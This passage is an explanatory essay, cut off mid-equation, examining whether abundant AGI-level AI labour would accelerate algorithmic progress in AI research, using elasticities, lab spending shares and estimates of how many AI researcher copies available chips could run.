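# Whether abundant AI labour would speed up AI research

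## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI systems improve partly because developers buy more or better chips, and partly because they learn to do more with the chips they have. The second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress. It can come from a new network design, a better training procedure, cleaner data or more efficient code.

Until a few years ago, human researchers did all the thinking behind AI research. According to a long-standing argument in AI forecasting, algorithms would improve much faster if AI systems did this thinking about as well as people and in far greater numbers, even if nobody built another chip. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a reason to look at software first: a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually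 takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### Algorithmic progress in one case

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Such models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their "loss" measures how badly they predict, so lower is better. GPT-2's loss is a convenient fixed target for tracking how much compute it takes to train a model that predicts text equally well. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this amount fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They define algorithmic efficiency, written A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. On this measure, A rose about 700-fold in seven years, which is roughly nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months.

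The number is better as an illustration than a measurement. It comes from a footnote that cites no source and refers to training "time". Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller accounting would consider what models can do beyond predicting text, and whether the gains are the same for large and small models.

Few developers want a cheaper GPT-2, so efficiency gains matter because they can be put to other uses. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two examples from OpenAI's models in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly provided similar performance at lower cost, while the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 produced a better model. Some software advances are harder to describe as efficiency gains. Training a model on human feedback, so that it behaves as a helpful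 assistant instead of merely continuing the text it is given, made models far more useful. It is hard to say how many doublings of efficiency that improvement was worth.

### What research consumes

Computing power, or compute for short, has three uses in an AI company.

- **Training compute** makes the model. Thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting one large network until it is ready for release.
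- **Experiment compute** pays for trial runs that test research ideas. A researcher who suspects that a different ordering of the training text would help can train two small models, one each way, and compare their losses.
- **Inference compute** runs finished models. A chatbot answering a customer uses it, and so does an AI system that spends the night rewriting a laboratory's training code.

Writers on the subject often use "compute" to refer to only one kind of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the word most commonly refers to training compute and sometimes to experiment compute. The paper's model covers only the compute used to run AI researchers, and the paper leaves the division of chips among all the uses to future work. That division matters because a chip running an AI researcher is not available for experiments.

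Research also needs intellectual labour, the thinking done by people or AI systems, which many papers call cognitive labour. Research effort, written R, combines labour and experiment compute into one measure. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its growth by weighting the growth of each input by that input's share of research spending. For example, if a laboratory spends 40% of its budget on labour and 60% on experiment compute, and its labour grows by 10% while its experiment compute stays the same, its research effort grows by about 4%. The weights assume that the laboratory already divides its budget so well that moving a dollar between compute and salaries would not produce more research.

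Four per cent more effort from ten per cent more labour is an elasticity of 0.4. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. For an output Y and an input X, it is

ε = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X.

If the elasticity stays at 0.4 however much labour the laboratory adds, effort grows as labour to the power 0.4. Doubling the labour raises effort by 32%, and a hundred times the labour raises it a little over sixfold. Much of the dispute about AI labour is about whether the elasticity would stay constant, since an input can be very valuable at today's quantities and nearly worthless at a hundred times those quantities.

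### From Good to Davidson

The British mathematician I. J. Good made a version of the argument in 1959, in a passage quoted by Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). He argued that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could start designing a better one, and at that point an explosion "will clearly occur". Good also guessed that no machine would be really useful until it was close to this critical point, so the change would come with little warning. That guess now looks wrong, since Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but that the resulting productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need.

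The better-known statement is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would be better at it than its makers and could design a better successor. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill take this passage as their starting point in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

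Good's inference holds as far as the better successor, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good was implicitly relying on repetition: the first machine builds the second, which builds the third, and so on. But repeated improvement need not produce an explosion. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine then designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

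So Good needed a claim about the size of the improvements, which he didn't make. Cunningham and colleagues express the missing condition as an elasticity. With human labour and chips fixed, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency has to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting the help that better AI systems give to research. Diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input can prevent this. Good also left out the equipment a machine designer would need to test designs, and the time each cycle of improvement takes. Ord calls this the generation time, and he shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

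Later writers worked on parts of this gap. Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the feedback with differential equations as early as 1985. According to the summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that the value of further AI progress would jump as machines neared human level. This would attract more funding, which would speed up progress from outside the feedback loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", came closer to the missing quantity. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) introduced "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is roughly how much additional thinking power results from investing computing and better algorithms in producing the intellectual labour that builds better minds.

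Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 gave Good's intelligence explosion explicit parameters that people could dispute. It replaced the single superhuman machine with a gradual handover of tasks to AI. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of human intellectual work, weighted by its economic value, to AI that could automate nearly all of it. His median estimate was three years. Over that period, effective compute, which accounts for both chips and the efficiency of the software running on them, would grow about ten-thousandfold.

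### The premises

Applied to AI research alone, and with the steps that Good skipped put back in, the argument runs like this:

1. Better algorithms come from research, and the scarce input to that research is thinking.
2. AGI-level systems, meaning AI systems that can do the intellectual work of a human researcher about as well as the human, can do that thinking.
3. Companies can run such systems in large numbers.
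4. Thinking added on that scale still turns into progress.
5. Therefore algorithmic progress would be much faster than it is now.

If researchers already had more good ideas than they could test, the scarce input would be chips rather than thinking, and extra researchers would mostly lengthen the queue for them. Data could also be the scarce input, or time, since a large training run can take three months or more. On the other side, Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This seems right, but it indicates only that labour matters at present numbers. Losing nine in ten researchers could slow progress dramatically even if having ten times as many would speed it up only a little.

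The second premise is close to true by definition, given how AGI-level systems are defined above. The main uncertainty is whether a given system meets that definition. A system might match researchers at coding, reading and analysis but lack research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth doing. It would then fall short of the definition, and the work left to people could limit the pace of research. Forethought replies that people could at least spend all their time on that work. This would ensure some speed-up, but how much depends on how much work is left.

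The reason to expect a large number of AI workers is that training a frontier model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies. This reasoning fails if each copy needs an enormous amount of computing to match a person. Forethought considers a bad case where a system must "think" for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the computing needed to fall quickly after that, so the problem would delay abundant AI labour more than rule it out. But that fall would itself have to come from further progress.

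The remaining premise is that more thinking keeps producing progress. This is different from the claim that thinking is scarce, because thinking could well be the scarce input today and stop being scarce once AI systems supply it in bulk. More thinking may then add less, since researchers who work at the same time can duplicate one another's work, some problems have to wait for the answers to others, and easy discoveries run out. The number of researchers may also be the wrong thing to count. Chan and colleagues remark that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If that is so, a million copies of an ordinary researcher are worth less than they sound, and a modest gain in the ability of each copy could be worth more than another million copies.

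### Three conclusions

"Much faster" covers several claims, and the evidence needed for each is very different.

The weakest claim is that AI labour would speed up AI research to some degree. This requires only that the elasticity of progress with respect to labour is positive, meaning that more labour produces more progress. Tools that save researchers time would be enough, so the claim doesn't depend on AGI-level systems.

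Chan and colleagues have in mind a speed-up large enough that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less, which implies something like a tenfold increase in pace. The table shows the speed-up that different combinations of extra labour and elasticity would produce. The values for both are illustrative, not estimates, and the calculation assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed and that the elasticity does not fall as labour grows.

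| Elasticity of progress to labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times the pace | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 16 times | 63 times |

A thousandfold increase in labour might therefore double the pace of progress or multiply it by sixty, so knowing how many AI researchers a data centre could run is not enough to predict the speed-up. Forethought guesses that the efficiency of AI software, which it thinks doubles about every six months, might double every month or two once AI systems do all the research. This would be a three- to sixfold speed-up, which Forethought calls a ballpark figure.

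Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps getting faster with no growth in chips or in the number of human researchers, because each improvement in AI helps to bring the next one sooner. A speed-up can be very large without being self-sustaining. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI software doubles in the first month after full automation, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before: 41 days, then 55, 74 and 100. Progress slows throughout, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months, compared with roughly threefold at one doubling every six months. In another scenario, the first doubling also takes a month, but each later one takes 63% as long as the one before: 19 days, then 12, then less than 8, and so on until progress reaches some limit.

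Authors use the phrase "intelligence explosion" in different ways, which makes this difference easy to miss. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold and allow that an explosion could be one big jump in pace with no acceleration after it. Two researchers could therefore expect the same course of events and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

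## How far AI research depends on thought rather than equipment

If thinking is the scarce input to AI research, this should be visible in an ordinary research project. One example is a project on sparse attention, a change to a model's architecture. Language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of a text with the others, and the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A researcher might suspect that a model could skip most of these comparisons and perform almost as well. If so, sparse attention would raise algorithmic efficiency.

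### From a hunch to a result

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Six of them stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but by their descriptions this took little time compared with carrying the ideas out. Ideas also seem to be plentiful. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, as saying that people have long lists of ideas they want to try. Good ideas may still be scarce, because researchers would also have long lists if they couldn't tell in advance which ideas would work.

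The next step is writing the code, which took up much of researchers' time in 2024. All of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, including senior researchers who spent part of their week managing others. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, and thought that an AI system able to add sparse attention to an existing model and test it would automate 60% of the job. Another thought the same ability would save hours or days in a project of several months. People's time is the main constraint at this step, because the chips can run almost nothing until the code exists.

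The researcher then trains two small models, one with the usual attention and one with sparse attention. People's time is still the limit at this stage. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which draws on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, found that a small experiment mostly takes coding time. If coding became much faster, laboratories could run many more small experiments without buying many more chips.

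If the sparse model comes out worse, either the idea or the code could be at fault, and the result alone doesn't show which. One of Owen's interviewees put debugging at about 70% of coding time, if it includes everything that happens after the code first fails to work. Another said that the hardest bugs are those that produce no error message, where the program runs to the end and gives a wrong answer. Forethought's interviewees also counted as bugs experiments that answer a confused question, where the researcher realises only after seeing the results that it was the wrong thing to ask. More careful thought would save computing power as well as time, and one interviewee expected a significant gain from avoiding all such mistakes.

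Methods can behave differently in models of different sizes. Forethought gives the example of training on human feedback, which may do nothing for a model like GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers therefore have to repeat a successful small experiment with larger models, and at that stage chips are scarce. One interviewee said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Better code would help less here, since researchers usually find most of the bugs in the small runs. Even a laboratory with chips to spare has to wait for a large run to finish, and its researchers may not know which run to do next until they see the result.

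Analysing the result is mostly thinking, but it requires a good measure of performance. Inference Magazine points out that a researcher working on a chess program could count the games it won, whereas "better" is much vaguer for a general-purpose model. Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks, which they find increasingly hard to design well. Benchmarks made of long tasks use a lot of compute, so this step also depends partly on equipment.

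An idea that fails early therefore uses mostly labour, while testing one in the large runs requires mostly chips and waiting. But both sets of interviews took place by 2024, and AI systems have since begun writing most of the code at the leading companies. That should have shortened the early steps more than the late ones.

The researchers don't quite agree on what the human work consists of. Douglas said a lot of it is introspection about why an idea failed, and "not pumping out thousands and thousands and thousands of lines of code". Inference Magazine infers that writing experiments is a small part of the job, which is hard to reconcile with what Owen heard. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since debugging also involves working out why an idea failed. Either way, the work is labour that people can do at a desk.

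### Patients, factories and regulators

Testing a new drug is different. Researchers can design the molecule and plan the trial at a desk, but then they have to recruit patients, treat them and wait. Finding out whether the drug prevents heart attacks over two years takes at least two years, however many researchers work on it.

Regulatory procedures also take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when everybody involved had reason to hurry. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the announcement of the final trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

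Developing a new process for making chips requires a factory. Engineers who want to try a different way of etching transistors have to send test wafers through a long series of manufacturing steps, on expensive machines that could otherwise be making products. This takes weeks, and if the wafers come out badly, the engineers have to start again. Simulations can replace some of the tests, but only where people already understand the physics well enough. Inference Magazine expects the number of experiments people can run to be the main limit in chip research, robotics and biomedicine.

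AI research avoids most of these delays. Every step of the sparse-attention project happens on a computer, so an AI system with the right access could do all of it. Small runs can give an answer within hours. A laboratory with enough chips can test a hundred variants at once, without recruiting patients or getting a regulator's approval. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists computer science, mathematics and computational biology among the fields that abundant AI labour would speed up most. It predicts a smaller speed-up in drug development and high-energy particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

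Some areas of AI are exceptions because they depend on physical data. One of Forethought's interviewees noted that robotics is severely short of real-world data, and that AI systems for protein folding or controlling fusion reactors must be tested against physical measurements. For language models, however, the comparison with other sciences gives good reason to expect that AI labour could do all of the research and get results quickly.

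But research that needs no physical laboratory may still need much besides labour. If a trial run takes ten thousand chips for a month, extra labour doesn't supply the chips. Particle physics is on the list of slow fields partly because its experiments are expensive, and AI experiments can be expensive too. Looking at what AI laboratories spend money on helps show how much of AI research is labour.

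### What the money buys

AI research is usually compared with research at American universities, whose spending the US National Science Foundation surveys. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses this survey to calculate the share of each field's research spending that goes on equipment, and estimates the same share for deep learning, the kind of AI behind today's language models. The table compares these results with three interpretations of OpenAI's reported spending for 2024.

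| Research | Share going to equipment or compute |
|---|---|
| US universities, all fields | about 4% |
| US universities, chemistry | 14% |
| US universities, physics and materials science | 15% |
| Deep learning for computer vision, 2012–2021 | 29–44% |
| OpenAI 2024, salaries against "research compute" only | 59% |
| OpenAI 2024, with adjustments to both sides | about 75% |
| OpenAI 2024, salaries against all reported R&D compute | 85% |

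The first OpenAI figure compares $1 billion of research compute with $700 million of salaries. The second covers only research staff, but includes the shares they receive as well as their pay, and a broader range of research costs. Even 75% may be too low. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's reported R&D compute spending for 2024 was split into $3 billion of "compute to train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization", and that the meaning of the split isn't entirely clear. If both belong in the total, compute comes to $4 billion against the same $700 million of salaries, which gives the last figure in the table. Labour's share at OpenAI in 2024 could therefore be anywhere from about 15% to 41%, depending on how one interprets the reported figures.

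Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries, which is also within that range. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but this is less helpful because Epoch could not separate staff costs from the rest.

Besiroglu and colleagues based their much lower figure for compute on 151 image-recognition models from published papers, rather than on budgets. They compared each model's accuracy with the standard of its time, taking account of the compute behind it and the quality of its research team. To rate the teams, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records. When they pooled both vision tasks, 1%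 more compute went with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more "human capital" with 0.28% to 0.30%. With these returns, a laboratory would do best to spend a little over a third of its money on compute.

The study by Besiroglu and colleagues is useful because it doesn't depend on anybody's accounts, but it doesn't directly measure how much compute contributes to algorithmic progress. A team can raise a model's accuracy by training a bigger version of it, with no new idea. The study counts that as progress, which probably makes compute look more productive than it is at finding better methods. On the other hand, the data includes only the compute used for the published models, not for failed attempts. The study also covers only two vision tasks, in a period when research budgets were far smaller.

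The university figures also need care, because the survey counts capital equipment and software, whereas a cloud computing bill also covers electricity and the building. The rest of a university's budget pays for materials and for technicians who spend the day preparing samples, as well as for thought. A field can therefore spend most of its money on people and still have little use for a million extra thinkers, if it pays those people mainly for physical work. Almost all the labour in AI research is thinking, so the labour share is a fairer measure of how much thought matters there. Even so, the figures would need a very large correction to make frontier AI research look less dependent on equipment than physics.

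Besiroglu and colleagues regard AI research's dependence on computers as an advantage. Investors can add computers much faster than a country can add scientists, so research that relies on computers can speed up as investment grows. But the argument about AI labour concerns the case where the number of chips is fixed, and there the same dependence is a disadvantage.

### Experiments and final training runs

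A high compute bill could just mean that finished models are expensive to make. In that case, most of the chips would be used for something closer to manufacturing than research, and a shortage of chips might not slow the search for better algorithms very much.

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and that the other 90% went to work that didn't directly produce a released model. To reach this figure, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, then compared the total with the company's reported spending on compute. Inference Magazine had guessed that AI companies use two or three times as much compute to train the next model as they do for experiments, though it called its own numbers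 extremely rough. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, those proportions are reversed.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern as at OpenAI at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which published financial details when they sold shares to the public. Cunningham and colleagues add a similar finding by Morrison and colleagues (2026) for the OLMo 3 family of models. The Chinese result is more surprising, because companies behind the frontier can copy what the leaders have already worked out. Epoch AI observes that the two companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Evidently, a company that knows a method works elsewhere still has to get it working on its own models.

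The 90% covers more than testing new ideas. Denain and Wu include the compute that companies use to generate artificial training data and to train models they never release. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI likewise leaves "derisking runs" out of the final-run total, although these are rehearsals for a large training run rather than a search for a new method. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the 90% goes to testing new ideas.

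Spending figures also overstate how much computation the experiments involve. Denain and Wu explain that chips do less useful work during research than during a final run, because they stand idle between experiments, when jobs fail and while people debug. This slightly strengthens the case for labour, since faster workers could reduce the idle time and get more experiments out of the same chips. One of Forethought's interviewees thought there was little left to gain, because companies already work hard to keep their chips busy, but said this mainly of large experiments.

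Newer spending figures are much larger, but they are less informative about research because they include the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. Staff numbers at the frontier companies grew more slowly, by only two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Compute's share of research spending has therefore probably gone up since 2024, unless pay per person rose very steeply or nearly all the new compute went to customers.

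Labour and compute are also becoming harder to separate. When an AI system writes a researcher's code, it is doing labour, but the spending is counted as compute. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large this cost is compared with salaries and experiments. As this cost grows, a rising compute share will no longer be good evidence that experiments matter more, because part of the compute will be AI labour.

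### Why a cost share measures an elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues treat an input's share of spending as its elasticity. A short derivation shows why this works for a laboratory that gets as much research as it can for its money.

Suppose a laboratory buys labour L at a price w and experiment compute E at a price p, and combines them into research effort R. If another dollar of labour added more effort than another dollar of compute, the laboratory could move a dollar from compute to labour and come out ahead. It has no reason to stop until the last dollar adds the same amount, m, on either side:

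(∂R/∂L) / w = (∂R/∂E) / p = m.

The elasticity of effort with respect to labour is (∂R/∂L) × L/R. Since ∂R/∂L equals mw, this becomes

ε_L = m × wL / R,

and in the same way ε_E = m × pE / R. Now wL is the laboratory's bill for labour and pE is its bill for compute, so the two elasticities are in the same proportion as the two bills. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that doubling both inputs doubles R. The elasticities then add up to one, and each equals its input's share of spending:

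ε_L = wL / (wL + pE).

The assumption about doubling is harmless because R is only an index of input. Whether twice the effort brings twice the progress is a separate question.

A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on labour and $2 billion on compute has a labour share of one third. Ten per cent more labour would cost it $100 million, or about 3% of its budget. Because the last dollar spent on labour adds as much to research as the last dollar spent on compute, research effort would also rise by about 3%. Across the range of labour shares that OpenAI's accounts allow, the rise would be between about 1.5% and 4%.

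In practice, companies may not divide their money this well. Cunningham and colleagues say that the shares then reflect what a company believes each input is worth, which is still informative, though beliefs can be wrong. A shortage of chips would distort the shares more predictably. If a company wants more chips at the going price and can't get them, its last dollar of compute adds more than its last dollar of labour. The labour share then overstates what extra labour would add.

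Inference Magazine argues that AI companies are in roughly this position, short of compute rather than researchers. A cluster of chips costs billions of dollars, while a researcher costs at most a few million a year, so it argues that a company with chips to spare should hire more people. This is sensible advice, but a company that follows it will keep hiring until another dollar spent on salaries is worth no more than another dollar spent on chips. At that point, extra labour is still worth its cost and neither input alone is the bottleneck, so the difference in cost doesn't prove that companies are short only of compute.

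Douglas guessed that Google's Gemini programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", which allows a rough check on the figures in the example. If a single elasticity covered the whole increase, it would have to be about 0.7, since 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5. That would leave at most about 0.3 for labour, close to the example's one-third share. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because Douglas was guessing aloud and his compute presumably included chips for training as well as for experiments.

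This reasoning applies only to a laboratory near its present mix of inputs. An extra dollar spent on labour is worth as much today as an extra dollar spent on compute because the laboratory has adjusted one to the other. If labour grows while the number of chips stays fixed, the two stop being equally valuable, and labour's share of today's spending no longer gives the elasticity of research output with respect to labour.

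The effect of adding labour depends on how easily it can replace compute, as two imaginary laboratories illustrate. Let R be research effort, L labour and E compute, with L and E both equal to 1 today. In the first laboratory, R = L^(1/3) × E^(2/3). In the second, 1/R = (1/3)/L + (2/3)/E. Both spend a third of their money on labour, so their accounts look the same. If compute stays fixed, 10% more labour raises effort by 3.2% in the first and 3.1% in the second, a difference too small to detect in practice. Doubling labour raises effort by 26% in the first and 20% in the second. With far larger increases, effort keeps growing in the first laboratory but can never rise more than 50% above today's level in the second.

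## How much research labour AGI-level systems would supply

Whether a laboratory could increase its labour that much depends on how many AI researchers its chips can run. The labour they supply is a product of a few quantities:

labour = (chips ÷ chips per copy) × speed relative to a person × hours relative to a person.

A copy is one run of a trained model working on its own task.

### From chips to full-time researchers

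AI companies use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI expresses their total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers, so about 870,000 went to R&D. If it used a tenth of those to run AI researchers and kept the rest for experiments and training, the AI researchers would have 87,000.

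Nobody knows how many chips a copy of an AGI-level system would need, so this example uses an existing model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much text Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, at that time the most capable open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A researcher has to keep track of a lot of code and earlier results, so Epoch's longest setting, with 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, is probably the right comparison. In that setting, 3.4 million Blackwell chips would produce about 500 million tokens a second, or 147 per chip. If each copy produces 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed Epoch assumed, one chip can run about four copies. Counting a Blackwell chip as two and a half H100s, OpenAI's 87,000 H100-equivalents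 would run about 146,000 copies.

The speed of a copy is harder to compare with a person's. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two methods. The first starts from an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second, so a copy writing 35 tokens a second is about four times as fast as a person. The second is based on how many tokens a model needs to complete a task. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens a second, a copy produces 126,000 tokens an hour, so it would work at between about 0.13 and 1.26 times human speed. If it needs 300,000 tokens for an hour of human work, it runs at about 0.42 times human speed. The second method seems better, because it measures work done rather than words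 produced.

A copy can also work 24 hours a day, three times as long as a person. The 146,000 copies would therefore do the work of 146,000 × 0.42 × 3, or about 180,000 full-time researchers. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, many of whom aren't researchers.

The next table changes the assumptions one at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Full-time researchers |
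|---|---|
| None | 180,000 |
| OpenAI has the fewest or most chips in Epoch's range | 130,000 or 230,000 |
| All R&D chips run AI researchers | 1.8 million |
| 25,000 tokens of input instead of 128,000 | 2.2 million |
| 100,000 tokens for an hour of human work | 550,000 |
| 1 million tokens for an hour of human work | 55,000 |
| People take weekends off and copies don't | 260,000 |
| Each copy needs ten times as many chips | 18,000 |
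| Ten times as many chips and 1 million tokens an hour | 5,500 |

The number of chips is the best-known quantity here and makes the least difference. Input length matters a lot because the model has to read a stored record of all the preceding text for every token it writes. With long inputs, the chips spend most of their time moving this record in and out of memory. Model size also matters. An AGI-level system could be much larger than Kimi K2.6, or need far more tokens per hour of work. If both were true, the supply of research labour would be smaller than the industry's present workforce.

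Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Nearly all of the gap between 7 million and 180,000 arises because Epoch AI counted all the chips that OpenAI then had for running models, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that each would produce about eight times as many tokens. Epoch AI also tried dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, and got about 100,000 workers. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* uses a rule of thumb of one human-equivalent worker per H100-equivalent, which would mean about 100 million workers in 2030. The example here gives about two per H100-equivalent, but both calculations are too rough for the close match to mean much.

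None of these workers can yet do everything a researcher does, and Epoch AI says that its figure of 7 million applies only to tasks that AI systems can already perform. But the estimates do show that if AGI-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's models, a company could have many times its present research labour without buying more chips.

Software improvements would also increase the supply on the same chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs the company's models. This and related improvements cut the cost of serving them by 20%, which lets the same chips run 25% more copies. The model also improved a smaller program that predicts its next few tokens in advance, which made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate,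 together they would raise the 180,000 researchers in the example to about 265,000.

### What the copies displace

Giving chips to AI researchers leaves fewer for experiments. In the earlier example of a laboratory where R = L^(1/3) × E^(2/3), moving a tenth of the chips from experiments to AI researchers lowers E by 10%, which by itself lowers research effort by about 7%. The laboratory needs 23% more labour to make up the loss. If the chips supply many times the labour of the present staff, the gain far exceeds the loss.

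Each additional chip that a laboratory moves from experiments to running AI systems helps less than the one before. Suppose AI systems do all the research labour, and the laboratory gives a share s of its chips to them and the rest to experiments. Research effort is then proportional to s^(1/3) × (1 − s)^(2/3), which is highest when s is one third. Beyond that point, moving more chips reduces effort, because the loss of experiments outweighs the extra AI labour.

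The best share of chips to give AI researchers is one third only if labour can keep replacing experiments. In the other laboratory, where 1/R = (1/3)/L + (2/3)/E, it can't, and the best share is much smaller. If running AI researchers on every chip would supply 100 times today's labour, this laboratory should run them on only about 7% of its chips. The more labour each chip supplies, the smaller the best share, because experiments become the scarce input sooner.

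OpenAI has begun to move chips in this direction. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reported the 100-fold rise in coding inference's share of research compute over six months, doesn't give the share itself. It must have started below 1%, since no share can exceed 100%, but it could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. A 50% share would leave much less compute for experiments than a 1% share. Over the same period, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, increased their token use within the company about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that neither number measures research progress.

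Spending per researcher gives a better idea of the price. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users were each spending over $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the labour is not free. Willison (2026) notes that the median was close to zero in February and rose most steeply from late July, when he guesses staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

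OpenAI also reports that its agents now run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, not output, so it can't be compared directly with the 180,000 full-time researchers in the example.

Chips seem to move easily between uses. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allotted to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. These were all training and experiment workloads, so the episode doesn't show how OpenAI would choose between experiments and AI researchers. But it suggests that few chips would sit idle, and that giving them to AI researchers would mean taking them from something else.

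AI companies also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough measures of demand are growing about tenfold. If that continues, a company that uses chips to run AI researchers will lose sales as well as experiments. A company that valued research enough could still move chips from serving customers to research, or rent more, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

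### Why 900 times the labour is not 900 times the progress

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the speed-up from fully automated research. It assumes that each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, so labour increases 900-fold. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI systems doing the work of 900,000 people. Under the assumptions of the example above, running them would take about half of OpenAI's R&D chips.

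Progress would speed up by much less than 900 times, even with unlimited chips for experiments. Economists usually write the rate of progress as

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),

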